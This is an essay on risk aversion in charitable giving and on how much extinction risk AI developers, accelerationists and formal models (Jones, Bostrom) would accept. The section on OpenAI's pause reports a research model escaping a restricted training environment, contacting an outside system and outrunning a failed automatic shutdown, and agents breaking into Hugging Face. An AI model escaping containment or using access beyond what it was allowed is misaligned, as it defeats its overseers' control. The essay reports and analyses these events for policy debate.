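Greaves and colleagues suspect that many of these donors want their own lives to be meaningful. A donor who gives up comforts to save hundreds of children has done something significant with her life. If she gives them up for work to prevent extinction instead, and that work turns out to make no difference, she may feel that she sacrificed them for nothing.

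If this is the motive, the two objections lose their force, because the donor no longer claims to be choosing what is best for the world. But many donors think that helping others is what makes their lives meaningful. It would be strange for them to find more meaning in choices that put their own role ahead of other people's welfare. Greaves and colleagues compare such a donor to Jacinta, who sees a child drowning and jumps in before a better-placed rescuer can, because she wants to be the one who saves the child.

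Clatterbuck doubts that the concern has to be about oneself. In her example, a philanthropist called Jane moves millions of dollars from feeding malnourished children to improving conditions on insect farms. Jane thinks there is only a 1% chance that insects can feel anything, but there are so many of them that the expected benefit is larger. An onlooker might object that the money will almost certainly do no good, without caring whether Jane's life is meaningful.

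Clatterbuck also finds it more plausible that meaning matters morally for humanity as a whole. It would be tragic if we spent all our resources helping creatures that felt nothing. But this is a reason for a community to spread its money, not for each member to do so. If 1,000 donors each back a different long shot, the community has a varied portfolio even though each donor has put all her money in one place. Rio and Renzo would also both take the risk if their risk aversion applied to what they achieved together. Greaves and colleagues ask why the relevant group should be just those two, and suspect that widening it leads back to ordinary benevolence.

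Clatterbuck also suggests that improvement might be good in itself. A life that starts badly and gets better can seem preferable to one that gets worse, even if both contain the same amount of happiness. If the same is true of the world, the totals in "Swap and sweeten" leave out something valuable, and project B may not dominate. But an improvement would presumably be just as good whoever brought it about, so this can't explain why Rio should care about his own share of the lives saved.

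### What counts as doing nothing?

To measure the difference she makes, a donor has to compare her action with doing nothing, and it isn't always clear what that means. If Mustafa has already set up a monthly payment to SCI, doing nothing could mean letting it continue or cancelling it. If the baseline is letting it continue, switching to AMF could do harm, because SCI might have worked and AMF might not. Greaves and colleagues assume for the sake of argument that a suitable baseline exists.

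Michael St. Jules, who has some sympathy for difference-making risk aversion, thinks the baseline causes serious problems. Almost any action might indirectly cause or prevent a tornado. Even if both are equally likely, the cautious donor gives more weight to the tornado she might cause, so she has a reason to do nothing.

The baseline can also lead her to leave other people's gambles in place. Suppose a foundation plans a project that is equally likely to save 100 people or kill 50, and she could persuade it to save 30 for certain instead. Compared with keeping quiet, her advice is equally likely to result in 70 more deaths or 80 fewer. Even mild aversion to risk in her own contribution would lead her to keep quiet, although speaking up would make the outcome safer and better on average.

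One of several revisions St. Jules proposes is to give less than proportional weight to large losses as well as large gains. The two tornadoes then cancel out, and the adviser should speak up. But in "Swap and sweeten" and in Rio and Renzo's case, the donors can only do good, so this revision changes nothing and both objections remain.

Another revision is to compare the worst result of acting with the worst result of doing nothing, and the best with the best, instead of comparing the results for each side of the coin. In "Swap and sweeten", project A improves both the worst and the best result by 10, while B improves the worst by 10 and the best by 10 + x, so the donor now chooses B, as she should. St. Jules notes that this always avoids dominated options, but makes her choices depend on the welfare of people and animals she can't affect. It also doesn't help Rio and Renzo. If each values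 his improvements at their square roots, he still plays safe, whatever the other does.

We could also stop treating inaction as special, for instance by measuring every option from the worst possible outcome. This avoids dominated choices, and Rio will now take the risk if he expects Renzo to take it. But someone who measures every result from one fixed outcome is just risk-averse about the world's total value. That attitude doesn't support Mustafa's split or Evie's reason for avoiding extinction work.

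If we instead use each option in turn as the baseline, the donor can become more willing to gamble than a risk-neutral person. St. Jules compares saving one life for certain with a one-in-a-million chance of saving a million. The safe option has a one-in-a-million chance of leaving 999,999 more people dead than the gamble would, and a donor averse enough to large losses will find that unacceptable. Many of these revisions also allow the ranking of two options to depend on whether a third is available.

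### How much do these attitudes change the ranking of causes?

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities used simulations to compare several charitable projects under different attitudes to risk. The projects included AMF's bed nets, campaigns to free hens from cages, two projects for farmed shrimp, and "risky" and "conservative" projects to reduce the risk of catastrophe. The risky version has a higher expected value but is more likely to do nothing and less certain to help rather than harm. She simulated each version twice, once with benefits that last 100 to 1,000 years and once with benefits that last 10,000 to 100,000 years.

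The study separates three kinds of caution: fear of bad states of the world, fear that one's own project will achieve nothing or do harm, and fear of uncertain probabilities. It models the first by applying Buchak's formula to the state of the whole world, as the previous section described, and the second by applying the same formula to the difference each project makes.

Duffy also modelled a donor who values lowering the probability of a catastrophe, even if the catastrophe would never have happened. This donor worries about not knowing how much a project changes that probability, so she gives extra weight to pessimistic estimates.

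The scores in the table are roughly powers of ten. A score of 3 means that $1,000 produces at least 1,000 units of value, and −3 means that it does more than 1,000 units of harm. The units can differ between columns, so only scores in the same column are comparable.

| Project | Risk-neutral | Fears achieving nothing or doing harm | Values lower risk, fears uncertain odds | Fears bad worlds | Fears bad worlds and uncertain odds |
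|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky catastrophe work, long benefits | 5 | −5 | −5 | 4 | −4 |
| Conservative catastrophe work, long benefits | 4 | −3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Risky catastrophe work, shorter benefits | 3 | −3 | −3 | 2 | −2 |
| Conservative catastrophe work, shorter benefits | 2 | −1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Cleaner water for farmed shrimp | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
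| Stunning shrimp before slaughter | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| AMF bed nets | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The most striking result is that catastrophe work does so badly in the second column of scores. The donor in that column would prefer a chance of saving 1,000 people to saving 10 for certain only if the chance were at least 5%, compared with 1% for a risk-neutral donor. Even a donor with a threshold of 3% would reject all the catastrophe projects. If the risk function is a power of the probability, a donor with that 3% threshold is only mildly cautious and would value an even chance of saving 100 people as much as saving about 40 for certain.

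The scores are negative because the projects might backfire. Suppose a project has a 2-in-a-million chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 1-in-a-million chance of causing an equally large one. With the risk function r(p) = p^1.5, success gets a weight of about 3 in a billion, and backfiring gets about 1.5 in a million. At that chance of success, the project would have to be about 1,000 times as likely to prevent a catastrophe as to cause one before this donor would fund it.

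The ranking therefore depends heavily on what counts as making a difference. The conservative project with long benefits scores −3 if the donor cares about whether she prevents a catastrophe, and 4 if she values lowering the probability of one. Clatterbuck also asks which of these a difference-making donor should want, and the answer affects the ranking more than small changes in how cautious the donor is.

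Caution also affects choices within a cause. A campaign for road safety laws with about a 24% chance of success has nearly the same expected value as AMF, but low to moderate aversion to achieving nothing cuts its value relative to AMF by at least half. Cage-free campaigns do best, at more than ten times the cost-effectiveness of AMF under almost every attitude tested. However, they are judged to do more harm than good at the highest level of one kind of difference-making risk aversion, which gives extra weight to very large harms.

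Many of the inputs are guesses, and the water project for shrimp is hypothetical. The model also leaves out side effects, which matter a lot to someone who fears doing harm. One reader of Clatterbuck's defence pointed out that saving human lives can increase the number of animals people eat, so a donor who gives animals enough weight may not find bed nets safe either.

### Reasons to spread donations

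In May 2026, Rethink Priorities (2026) launched a fund that divides donations between global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. The model behind it scores each recipient over six time periods and under eight attitudes to risk, from risk neutrality to giving much more weight to avoiding harm. It then combines the results from 14 worldviews, some of which give no weight to the far future.

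Rethink Priorities argues for diversifying because our moral and empirical judgements are uncertain and because returns diminish as a fund receives more money. Neither reason requires a donor to care whether her own gift works. Its model assumes a budget of $200 million, which is large enough for diminishing returns to matter, unlike Mustafa's $1,000.

*Most donors get risk wrong* (Lewars 2026) gives a less flattering explanation of donors' caution. Lewars, who advises large donors, finds that many of them hold their wealth in a single volatile stock but fund only the most thoroughly tested charities. He thinks a failed grant hurts more than a failed investment because it is embarrassing to explain to a spouse or colleague. He suggests putting about 70% of donations into well-evidenced work, 20–30% into funds that make many risky grants, and at most 10% directly into long shots.

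Lewars warns that a donor who makes five risky grants, each with a 4% chance of a huge success, has an 82% chance of having none. That is a problem for a donor who wants a success of her own, but 100 donors who each did this would make 500 grants and expect 20 huge successes between them. A benevolent donor should be content to be one of those who fail, though Lewars doubts that most donors would keep giving after a year of failures.

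## How much extinction risk have AI developers and accelerationists said they would accept?

Unlike a donor who backs long shots with her own money, companies that build AI systems more capable than people may be risking everyone's lives, and some of their staff think they are. It is hard to tell how much of that risk developers would accept, because hardly anyone has named the largest risk they would take. Some people predict how likely a catastrophe is. Others argue that building is right because rivals will build anyway, or say that AI could replace humanity without great loss. A forecast doesn't show how much risk someone would accept, just as a surgeon who thinks an operation has a 10% chance of killing the patient hasn't yet said whether to operate.

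### Aaronson's Faust parameter

The clearest figure comes from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who was working on safety at OpenAI when he wrote *Should GPT exist?* in February 2023. He defined a person's "Faust parameter" as the highest probability of existential catastrophe they would accept so that everyone could learn the answers to humanity's greatest questions, if those answers exist. His examples included the true theory of quantum gravity and the nature of consciousness. He confessed that his own parameter "might be as high as 0.02".

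If we value the catastrophe at 0 and a future without the answers at 1, a risk-neutral person with this limit must think the answers would make the future about 2% better. Someone who squares the probability of the good outcome, as Buchak's theory allows, would have to think they made it about 4% better. A stated limit therefore depends on both how good the speaker thinks the prize is and how much they dislike risk, and we can't separate the two from the number alone. The limit also applies only to that prize. In Cowen's game, where the prize is a second Earth, a risk-neutral player would accept any extinction risk below 50%.

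Aaronson's bargain is simpler than the real choice because it delivers all the answers at once. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had proved one of mathematics' seven Millennium Prize problems, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Part of what the bargain offers has come without the catastrophe, so the relevant risk now is only what getting the rest would require.

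One reader argued that Aaronson's position was inconsistent, because nobody could reasonably put the chance of AI dooming humanity below about 30%, so someone with a limit of 2% ought to oppose building it. Other readers mistook the 2% for his forecast. Aaronson corrected them in *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, but also put the chance that the race to build generative AI would play a central causal role in human extinction at around 2%. He thought the race was at least as likely to play a central role in saving humanity, and favoured continuing the research "with extreme caution".

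The risk AI adds depends on its chance of preventing extinction as well as its chance of causing it. Suppose AI has a 2% chance of causing an extinction that would not otherwise happen, and a 2% chance of preventing one that would. Humanity is then as likely to survive with AI as without it, so getting the answers adds no risk. If the chance of causing extinction is instead 30%, AI adds 28 percentage points of risk, which is 14 times Aaronson's limit. He and his critic could therefore have the same appetite for risk and still disagree completely about whether to proceed, because they estimate these chances differently.

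### Forecasts of catastrophe

Several developers have given much higher forecasts than Aaronson's. Axios reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in September 2026 that AI could kill all humans and that he put the chance above 10% within the next decade. *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026) gives a range of 10% to 20% for Elon Musk, who founded xAI, and 10% to 25% for Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both ranges are second-hand figures for "doom", with no definition or deadline, so they may not describe the same event as Hubinger's.

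Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has avoided putting a number on the risk. When a reporter stopped him on Capitol Hill on 30 July 2026, he called the odds of AI wiping out humanity "very low" but wouldn't give even a range, according to TMZ's *OpenAI's Sam Altman Won't Put a Number on A.I. Wiping Out Humanity* (2026). In 2023 he signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Platformer's *Sam Altman's second thoughts* notes that Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, signed it too.

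None of these statements is an acceptance of the risk. Hubinger was supporting a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and he added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan to align superintelligence. Musk came closer at the launch of xAI's Grok 4 in July 2025, when he said that AI would most likely be good for humanity, but that he had somewhat reconciled himself to the alternative because he would at least like to be alive to see it happen. That sounds like curiosity mixed with resignation. It includes no limit on the risk he would accept and no argument that the risk is worth taking.

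All these people kept building AI after warning about it, but we can only infer that they accepted the risk if their own work makes a catastrophe more likely, and many developers deny that it does.

### If others will build it anyway

In a podcast quoted in Windows Central's *OpenAI's Sam Altman just admitted he was "wrong" about AI*, Altman mocked people who build AI while saying that it has a 25% chance of destroying the world, and who race ahead because of "those bad guys". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the same kind of argument for racing, but for the whole country, in September 2026. Axios quotes him as saying that America can't pause "because the Chinese won't pause", and that nothing else would matter if China pulled ahead.

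OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), is more careful. In *An Alien Mind*, he writes that the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Models are becoming superhuman at breaking into computer systems, and he thinks there is little time to secure critical ones. Later models may have to stop rogue agents in real time or protect people from engineered pathogens. But he warns against using this as an excuse for recklessness, and calls racing forward at all costs "absurd" once one considers the stakes.

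Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 20% if a careful company drops out of the race and 18% if it stays in. Dropping out would raise the risk, so the company can justify staying without believing that an 18% risk is acceptable. But if a general halt would reduce the risk to 2%, the companies are together adding 16 percentage points of risk that none of them could remove alone. The company's argument for staying also fails if its presence makes rivals hurry, so that the risk would be only 15% without it. Nobody has reliable figures for these risks, and each company has an interest in believing that it is the careful one.

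A developer who sincerely relies on this argument should want everyone to be able to slow down together, as Pachocki does. He writes that OpenAI focuses on self-improving AI because he sees no other way to remain at the frontier, but he doesn't think greatly accelerating the research is the right collective choice. He hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, which auditors, government agencies or international bodies could enforce. OpenAI has also promised to advocate global standards for deciding when development should slow or stop. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman have since proposed that developers show their safeguards are adequate each time they want to pass an agreed threshold. They have not settled where the first threshold should be.

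Critics doubt that OpenAI's lobbying matches these proposals. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, said the company had tried to weaken or defeat bills in Massachusetts and other states that would require third-party audits. If he is right, OpenAI has resisted one of the measures that would make its argument for racing unnecessary.

### Successors to humanity

Some people think human extinction would be much less bad if AI carried on in our place. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, told the Dwarkesh Podcast in September 2025 that succession to digital intelligence or augmented humans was inevitable. He argued that no government represents all of humanity, that researchers will eventually discover how intelligence works and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power over time. He accepted that this could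 go well or badly, and said it was up to us whether to regard AIs as offspring we could be proud of.

Sutton calls replacement by AI inevitable, which is different from approving of it, and his argument gives no figure for acceptable risk. Anyone who values the successors highly should tolerate far more risk than someone who doesn't. Suppose again that AI's benefits would make the human future 2% better. A risk-neutral person who sees no value in a future without humans would accept up to a 2% chance of replacement. If she thinks a future run by AI would be worth 90% as much as ours, her limit rises to about 17%. If she thinks it would be just as good, she wouldn't object even to certain replacement. These calculations ignore the harm to people alive at the time, which would be slight if humanity dwindled peacefully over centuries and enormous if AI killed everyone.

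Effective accelerationism, an online movement that wants technology to advance as fast as possible, takes a similar view of our successors. Its founders wrote in 2022 that it had "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate" for intelligence and life. This is close to indifference about whether the future belongs to humans, though it doesn't imply that they want people to be killed.

The investor Marc Andreessen, another accelerationist, reasons differently. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he wrote that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he compared to murder. He wasn't weighing those deaths against a serious chance of extinction, because he had dismissed that danger a few months earlier as a category error. His wish to move fast therefore doesn't show that he would gamble with humanity's survival.

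### What would the public accept?

Surveys give more evidence about whether people want developers to slow down than about what odds of extinction they would tolerate. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025. Of these, 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% supported fast, unregulated development.

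That is a large majority against the present course, but "proved safe" could mean a 1% chance of disaster to one respondent and a one-in-a-billion chance to another. To compare the public with Aaronson, researchers would have to describe a benefit and ask people the highest chance of extinction they would accept to get it. Even then, the answers might be unreliable, since the jurors in Wilkinson's example treated chances of 1 in 100 and 1 in 1 million alike.

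A survey could at least show whether a sizeable minority would refuse any risk of extinction. Buchak and Pettigrew would count that refusal as a reason against imposing the risk, even if most people were willing to accept it.

### OpenAI's pause

How a company responds to failures is also evidence of how much risk it will accept. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model escaped a restricted training environment and contacted an outside system. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that monitors raised an alert within 15 minutes and that a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run continued for another two and a half hours until someone stopped it by hand.

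OpenAI suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models, and stopped running them with tools. It said work would resume once it had validated its fixes and finished more adversarial testing, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards. It also abandoned the training run for the model involved, and planned to start again with better alignment. The pause ended on 1 October. The company had already paused some training for two weeks in August, after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* lists that incident among the reasons for concern, along with early evidence that its forthcoming Astra model might reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, the higher of two danger levels in the company's safety rules.

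These pauses show that OpenAI will give up some time at the frontier after a failure far short of catastrophe, but not how large a chance of extinction it would tolerate. Two weeks before the September incident, Pachocki wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. OpenAI is unlikely to have solved those problems in eleven days, so it presumably resumed because it judged the remaining risk acceptable or thought that waiting would be worse.

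OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes the company's safeguards for research, internal use and public release. According to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), training is now offline, and a job stops automatically if monitors detect that a model has reached the internet. OpenAI can also cut off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. That is a great improvement on two and a half hours, provided that the automatic stop works this time. But the 35-second figure limits how long a failure lasts once someone notices it, and we can't convert that into a limit on the probability of catastrophe.

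OpenAI's general rule is no more precise. Its *Preparedness Framework* commits it not to deploy models with dangerous capabilities until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. An internal safety group advises on what that requires, and OpenAI's leaders can approve or reject the advice. A safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough, could make the standard easier for outsiders to check. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published during the September pause, calls such arguments an "aspirational north star". It says it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new abilities emerge at each level of capability.

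### Accepting a risk for everyone

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic researcher whose resignation Hubinger supported, accused his employer and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". The accusation has force even if the gamble is a good one. In Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's example, a lead climber shouldn't expose the people roped to her to serious danger without their consent, and an AI developer endangers far more people. Each developer's own limit on risk doesn't protect them either, because if five companies each took an independent 2% risk of extinction, the total risk would be nearly 10%.

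Aaronson had already answered a milder form of this complaint in 2023, when people were asking who gave OpenAI and Google the right to release language models. He asked who gave earlier entrepreneurs the right to release the printing press, electric power, cars and the internet, and by what right anyone could now take AI away from the people using it. If inventors had needed everyone's permission, we would have few inventions. But this is a much better defence of the chatbots of 2023, which as far as he knew had killed nobody, than of a system that its own makers think might kill everyone, because people did not have to weigh a 10% chance of extinction when they adopted the earlier inventions.

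Aaronson's other example, nuclear power, is harder to dismiss. Activists in the 1970s and 1980s fought it because they were sure they were protecting the world. Aaronson thinks they made the world more dependent on fossil fuels and helped cause today's climate crisis. People who block a technology also impose risks on others without asking them.

Altman denies that he would take the gamble. He told Shontell in September 2026 that no gamble with humanity is acceptable (the wording is the interviewer's), and that he would have no problem letting down his investors if he needed to pause or stop. Taken literally, this rules out accepting even the "very low" odds he had mentioned in July. He could reconcile the two statements by arguing that OpenAI's work doesn't add to the danger, or he may not count a very small risk as a gamble.

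A few weeks later, Altman said that "the world should accept some bad things happening" (Tom's Guide, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman on AI's future*). *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that he meant misuse, scams and hacks, and that he was arguing against Anthropic's call to slow down. In September he had described two ways AI could go "very badly" and said that we must avoid both (Scribner, 2026, *Sam Altman reveals the 2 AI threats that scare him most*). So he accepts ordinary harms in return for AI's benefits and says he rejects catastrophic ones.

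That distinction would be enough if developers could get the benefits of AI without adding any chance of catastrophe. If they can't, someone has to decide how much risk to accept for those benefits, including the lives AI might save from disease. The economist Charles Jones and the philosopher Nick Bostrom have both tried to calculate how much risk would be worth taking.

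## How much extinction risk do formal models say AI's benefits are worth?

In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks how long a planner should run an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill them all. The planner maximises the expected sum of everyone's utility and has no extra dislike of risk, so any caution she shows comes from how little good additional money does for people who are already well off.

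Each year of running the AI raises consumption per person by about 10% and carries a 1% chance of extinction. Jones calls his risk figures "completely made up" in the 2023 working-paper version, *The A.I. Dilemma*. To keep things simple, all the growth and danger arrive at once, and if humanity survives, consumption stays at its new level forever. If today's consumption is 1 and being dead has a utility of 0, running the AI for T years is worth

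e^(−0.01T) × u(e^(0.1T)).

The first factor is the chance of survival, and u is the utility a person gets each year from what they consume.

The planner should keep using the AI until the extra growth is no longer worth the lives it puts at risk. Jones estimates that a year of life is worth about $250,000 to the average American, who consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption. The AI adds ten percentage points of growth for each percentage point of extinction risk, so the planner should stop once people are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years of consumption.

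How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra money loses its value. Economists measure this with the coefficient of relative risk aversion, the same η as in the smallness argument, but applied to a person's own spending.

- If the coefficient is 1, utility is logarithmic: u(c) = 6 + log c. A year of life is then also worth 6 + log c years of consumption, which reaches ten only when consumption has grown 55-fold. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction is 1 − e^(−0.4), or about one in three.
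- If the coefficient is 2, u(c) = 7 − 1/c, and a year of life is worth 7c − 1 years of consumption. This reaches ten when consumption has risen by 57%. The planner stops after 4.5 years, with a 4% chance of extinction.
- If the coefficient is 3, she stops after 2.4 years and accepts about 2%.

The answers differ so much because a coefficient above 1 limits how much utility people can get from consumption. In the second case, utility is 6 today and can never exceed 7. If an AI could deliver infinite consumption immediately, and consumption would otherwise stay flat, the planner should accept at most a one-in-seven chance of extinction. At that risk, her expected utility is 6, the same as without the AI. With logarithmic utility, which has no such limit, she should accept any risk short of certain extinction, a conclusion Jones finds unappealing.

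The one-in-three result is also sensitive to the assumed yearly risk. If that risk is 2% instead of 1%, the AI offers only five points of growth per point of risk. A year of life is already worth more than that, so the planner should never switch the AI on, even with logarithmic utility. Houlden (2024), in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*, shows that the case for accepting high risks also weakens if the economy can grow without AI. In Jones's second model, consumption grows by 2% a year without AI. With a coefficient of 2, this lowers the acceptable risk for infinite consumption from 14% to 7%.

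Poorer people have more to gain, so with a coefficient of 2, someone who consumes half the American average should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% for 10% growth, compared with 1.7% for the average American. Jones also told the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research that the entrepreneurs designing AI may tolerate more risk than the average person (*At what point do we decide AI’s risks outweigh its promise?*).

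### Why longer lives change the answer

Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a single chance of extinction when the AI is switched on. It also allows AI to cut the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which raises life expectancy from 100 years to 200. The table shows the largest risk the planner should accept.

| Coefficient | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth and longer lives | Infinite consumption and longer lives |
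|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 27% | 27% |

For the more cautious planners, doubling lifespans matters far more than infinite wealth, because extra years of life aren't subject to the limit on how much wealth can improve a life. These planners discount the future by 1% a year, and the 1% death rate acts as another 1% discount. Doubling lifespans halves the death rate, which reduces the total discount from 2% to 1.5% and makes the future a third more valuable. That justifies a 25% chance of losing it, even if nobody gets any richer.

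A planner who would accept such a risk should still spend a lot to reduce it. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) values avoiding a 1% risk of death at $100,000 per person, which is more than annual GDP per person. If the danger falls within the next two decades, this value could justify spending 5% of GDP a year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending works. In most of the scenarios he considers, spending at least 1% of GDP a year is worthwhile even if we give no weight to future generations.

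### Surgery or Russian roulette?

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) treats longer lives as the main benefit of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people. Some critics compare building it to playing Russian roulette, but Bostrom thinks we are more like a patient with severe heart disease deciding whether to have a dangerous operation. She might die in surgery, but the disease will kill her if she does nothing. About 170,000 people die every day, so a world without superintelligence isn't safe for the people in it.

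His first calculation compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that superintelligence could give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live for another 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400, years on average. If launching has a probability x of killing everyone immediately, it raises life expectancy when

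(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, so x < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

The threshold falls to 33% if superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives. Risk aversion makes less difference. Someone who squares the probability of the good outcome, as Buchak's theory allows, would still accept an 83% risk. A ceiling on the value of a long life could matter more. If another 40 years would give someone half the maximum value a lifespan could have for her, she shouldn't accept a risk above 50%, even for immortality.

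### How long should we wait?

Bostrom then lets people delay the launch while safety research reduces the danger. Waiting costs the average person about a 2.5% chance of dying each year. If m₀ is the death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the death rate afterwards (1/1,400) and r is the rate at which the danger declines, people should launch when the risk of catastrophe falls to

(m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r).

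If research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year, the option of waiting lowers the acceptable risk from 97% to about 19%, even though the benefits and the people are the same. If research halves the risk every year, the acceptable risk falls to 3.4%. But if the risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at 69%, because they would gain so little by waiting.

Bostrom adds three complications. One is discounting, which gives less weight to years further in the future. Another is that life after a successful launch might be twice as good as life now. He also allows for diminishing returns to years of life, using a coefficient of 0.26 from research on health. That is far below Jones's coefficients for money and puts no ceiling on the value of a long life. These are some of the resulting delays:

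| Yearly fall in risk | Assumptions | Initial risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Basic model | none | none | none | 14.3 years |
| 1% | 3% discounting | none | none | 29.1 years | 75.8 years |
| 1% | All three complications | none | 4 days | 4.4 years | 31.7 years |
| 10% | Basic model | none | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 10% | 3% discounting | none | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
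| 10% | All three complications | none | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |
| 50% | Basic model | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | 3% discounting | 8 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 50% | All three complications | 4 months | 2.3 years | 3.6 years | 4.2 years |

A launch after a short delay can still be dangerous. With all three complications and an initial risk of 50%, people would face a 21% chance of extinction at launch if the risk fell by 10% a year, and a 48% chance if it fell by 1%.

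Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system they can study. In one case he considers, such a system already exists, and the risk falls at a yearly rate of 70% for about four months, then at 25% for a year, and more slowly after that. The best pause is 1.3 years if the initial risk is either 20% or 50%, and 6.3 years if it is 80%. He sums up his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should develop the system quickly, then be ready to pause before deploying it fully. In a version with safety tests, the best launch date depends on the results, and developers should launch sooner if the tests go well and later if they don't.

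He also warns that a badly designed pause could drive development underground, shift it to the military or turn into a permanent ban.

### Critics and replies

Bostrom's 97% is the acceptable risk on a person-affecting view, not all things considered. He leaves the impersonal view for later work and writes that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he said he wouldn't argue that the person-affecting view is correct, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view.

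The mathematician Olle Häggström doesn't think this excuses Bostrom, and in *Full speed ahead!* he accuses him of setting himself up for a "motte-and-bailey" defence, in which someone advances a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when criticised. Policymakers may remember the argument for moving fast and forget the restriction to existing people. Bostrom's wording invites this, because his conclusion calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" without qualification, although he restates the restriction a few sentences earlier.

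Häggström also objects that Bostrom ignores consent. A patient decides about her own operation, but whoever launches superintelligence decides for everyone. Häggström thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree first, and he suspects that most people would refuse even a 1% chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000. When a commenter raised a similar complaint, Bostrom answered that a patient can use an analysis of the trade-offs and still make the final decision. His answer is a good reason to do the calculation, but it implies that the result doesn't give anyone the authority to launch.

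The same commenter pointed out that people want things besides long and pleasant lives, such as happy children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting, but concern for ageing parents favours hurrying, and he thinks the two may roughly cancel out. He accepted that the wish for the world to continue belongs in a separate analysis. That wish doesn't cancel out, since hardly anyone has an equally strong wish for humanity to end.

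Another commenter applied the argument to people in 1500, supposing they could have taken a gamble with a 90% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of living for 1,400 years. By Bostrom's first calculation they should have accepted, and we would probably not exist. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens than on people who might live in future millennia, so his approach describes their priorities better than an impersonal view does. The commenter agreed that governments don't care equally about future people, but thought this was very different from being indifferent to extinction as long as everyone alive has a good life.

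Even modest concern for future people can delay the best launch date considerably. One reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all later generations. In the basic model, with an initial risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, this would let them wait about 11 years instead of eight months, reducing the risk at launch from about 19% to about 6%.

Other readers thought Bostrom had neglected alternative ways to live longer, such as anti-ageing medicine or preserving people's brains until doctors can revive them. His paper considers a medical breakthrough that lowers death rates before launch. If a system already exists and the initial risk is 50%, such a breakthrough lengthens the best pause from 1.3 years to 6.3, or to 14.9 with a lower discount rate. But he doesn't estimate how likely the breakthrough is. He replied that progress in longevity medicine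 or brain preservation would be a good reason to wait longer, but said that the medicine had advanced slowly and that few people had signed up for preservation.

The averaging can also favour a launch that is certain to kill almost everyone. Bostrom notes that we can read the probability of catastrophe as the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. If a launch were certain to kill 97% of people and give the rest 1,400 years each, the average would be 42 years, compared with 40 at present. Jones's planner also treats a 10% chance of extinction like the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones points out that many people think the two are different, which could justify more caution about extinction.

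### When future people count

On an impersonal view, a delay does very little harm compared with a permanent loss. Suppose humanity's future could last a billion equally good years. Postponing it by 1,000 years loses a millionth of its value, so the delay is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of extinction by more than one in a million. Bostrom himself made this kind of argument in a 2003 paper, *Astronomical Waste*. He now summarises it as saying that even very long delays in technology can be best on an impersonal view if they make an existential catastrophe less likely.

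But something else might destroy civilisation while we wait. Binder's timing model, from 2021, compares this background danger with the one-off danger of launching superintelligence. It assumes that a successful launch would end the background danger and that the value of doing so is too large for anything beforehand to matter. If h is the yearly rate of background extinction risk and r is again the rate at which safety research reduces the danger of launching, humanity should launch when that danger falls to

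h / (h + r).

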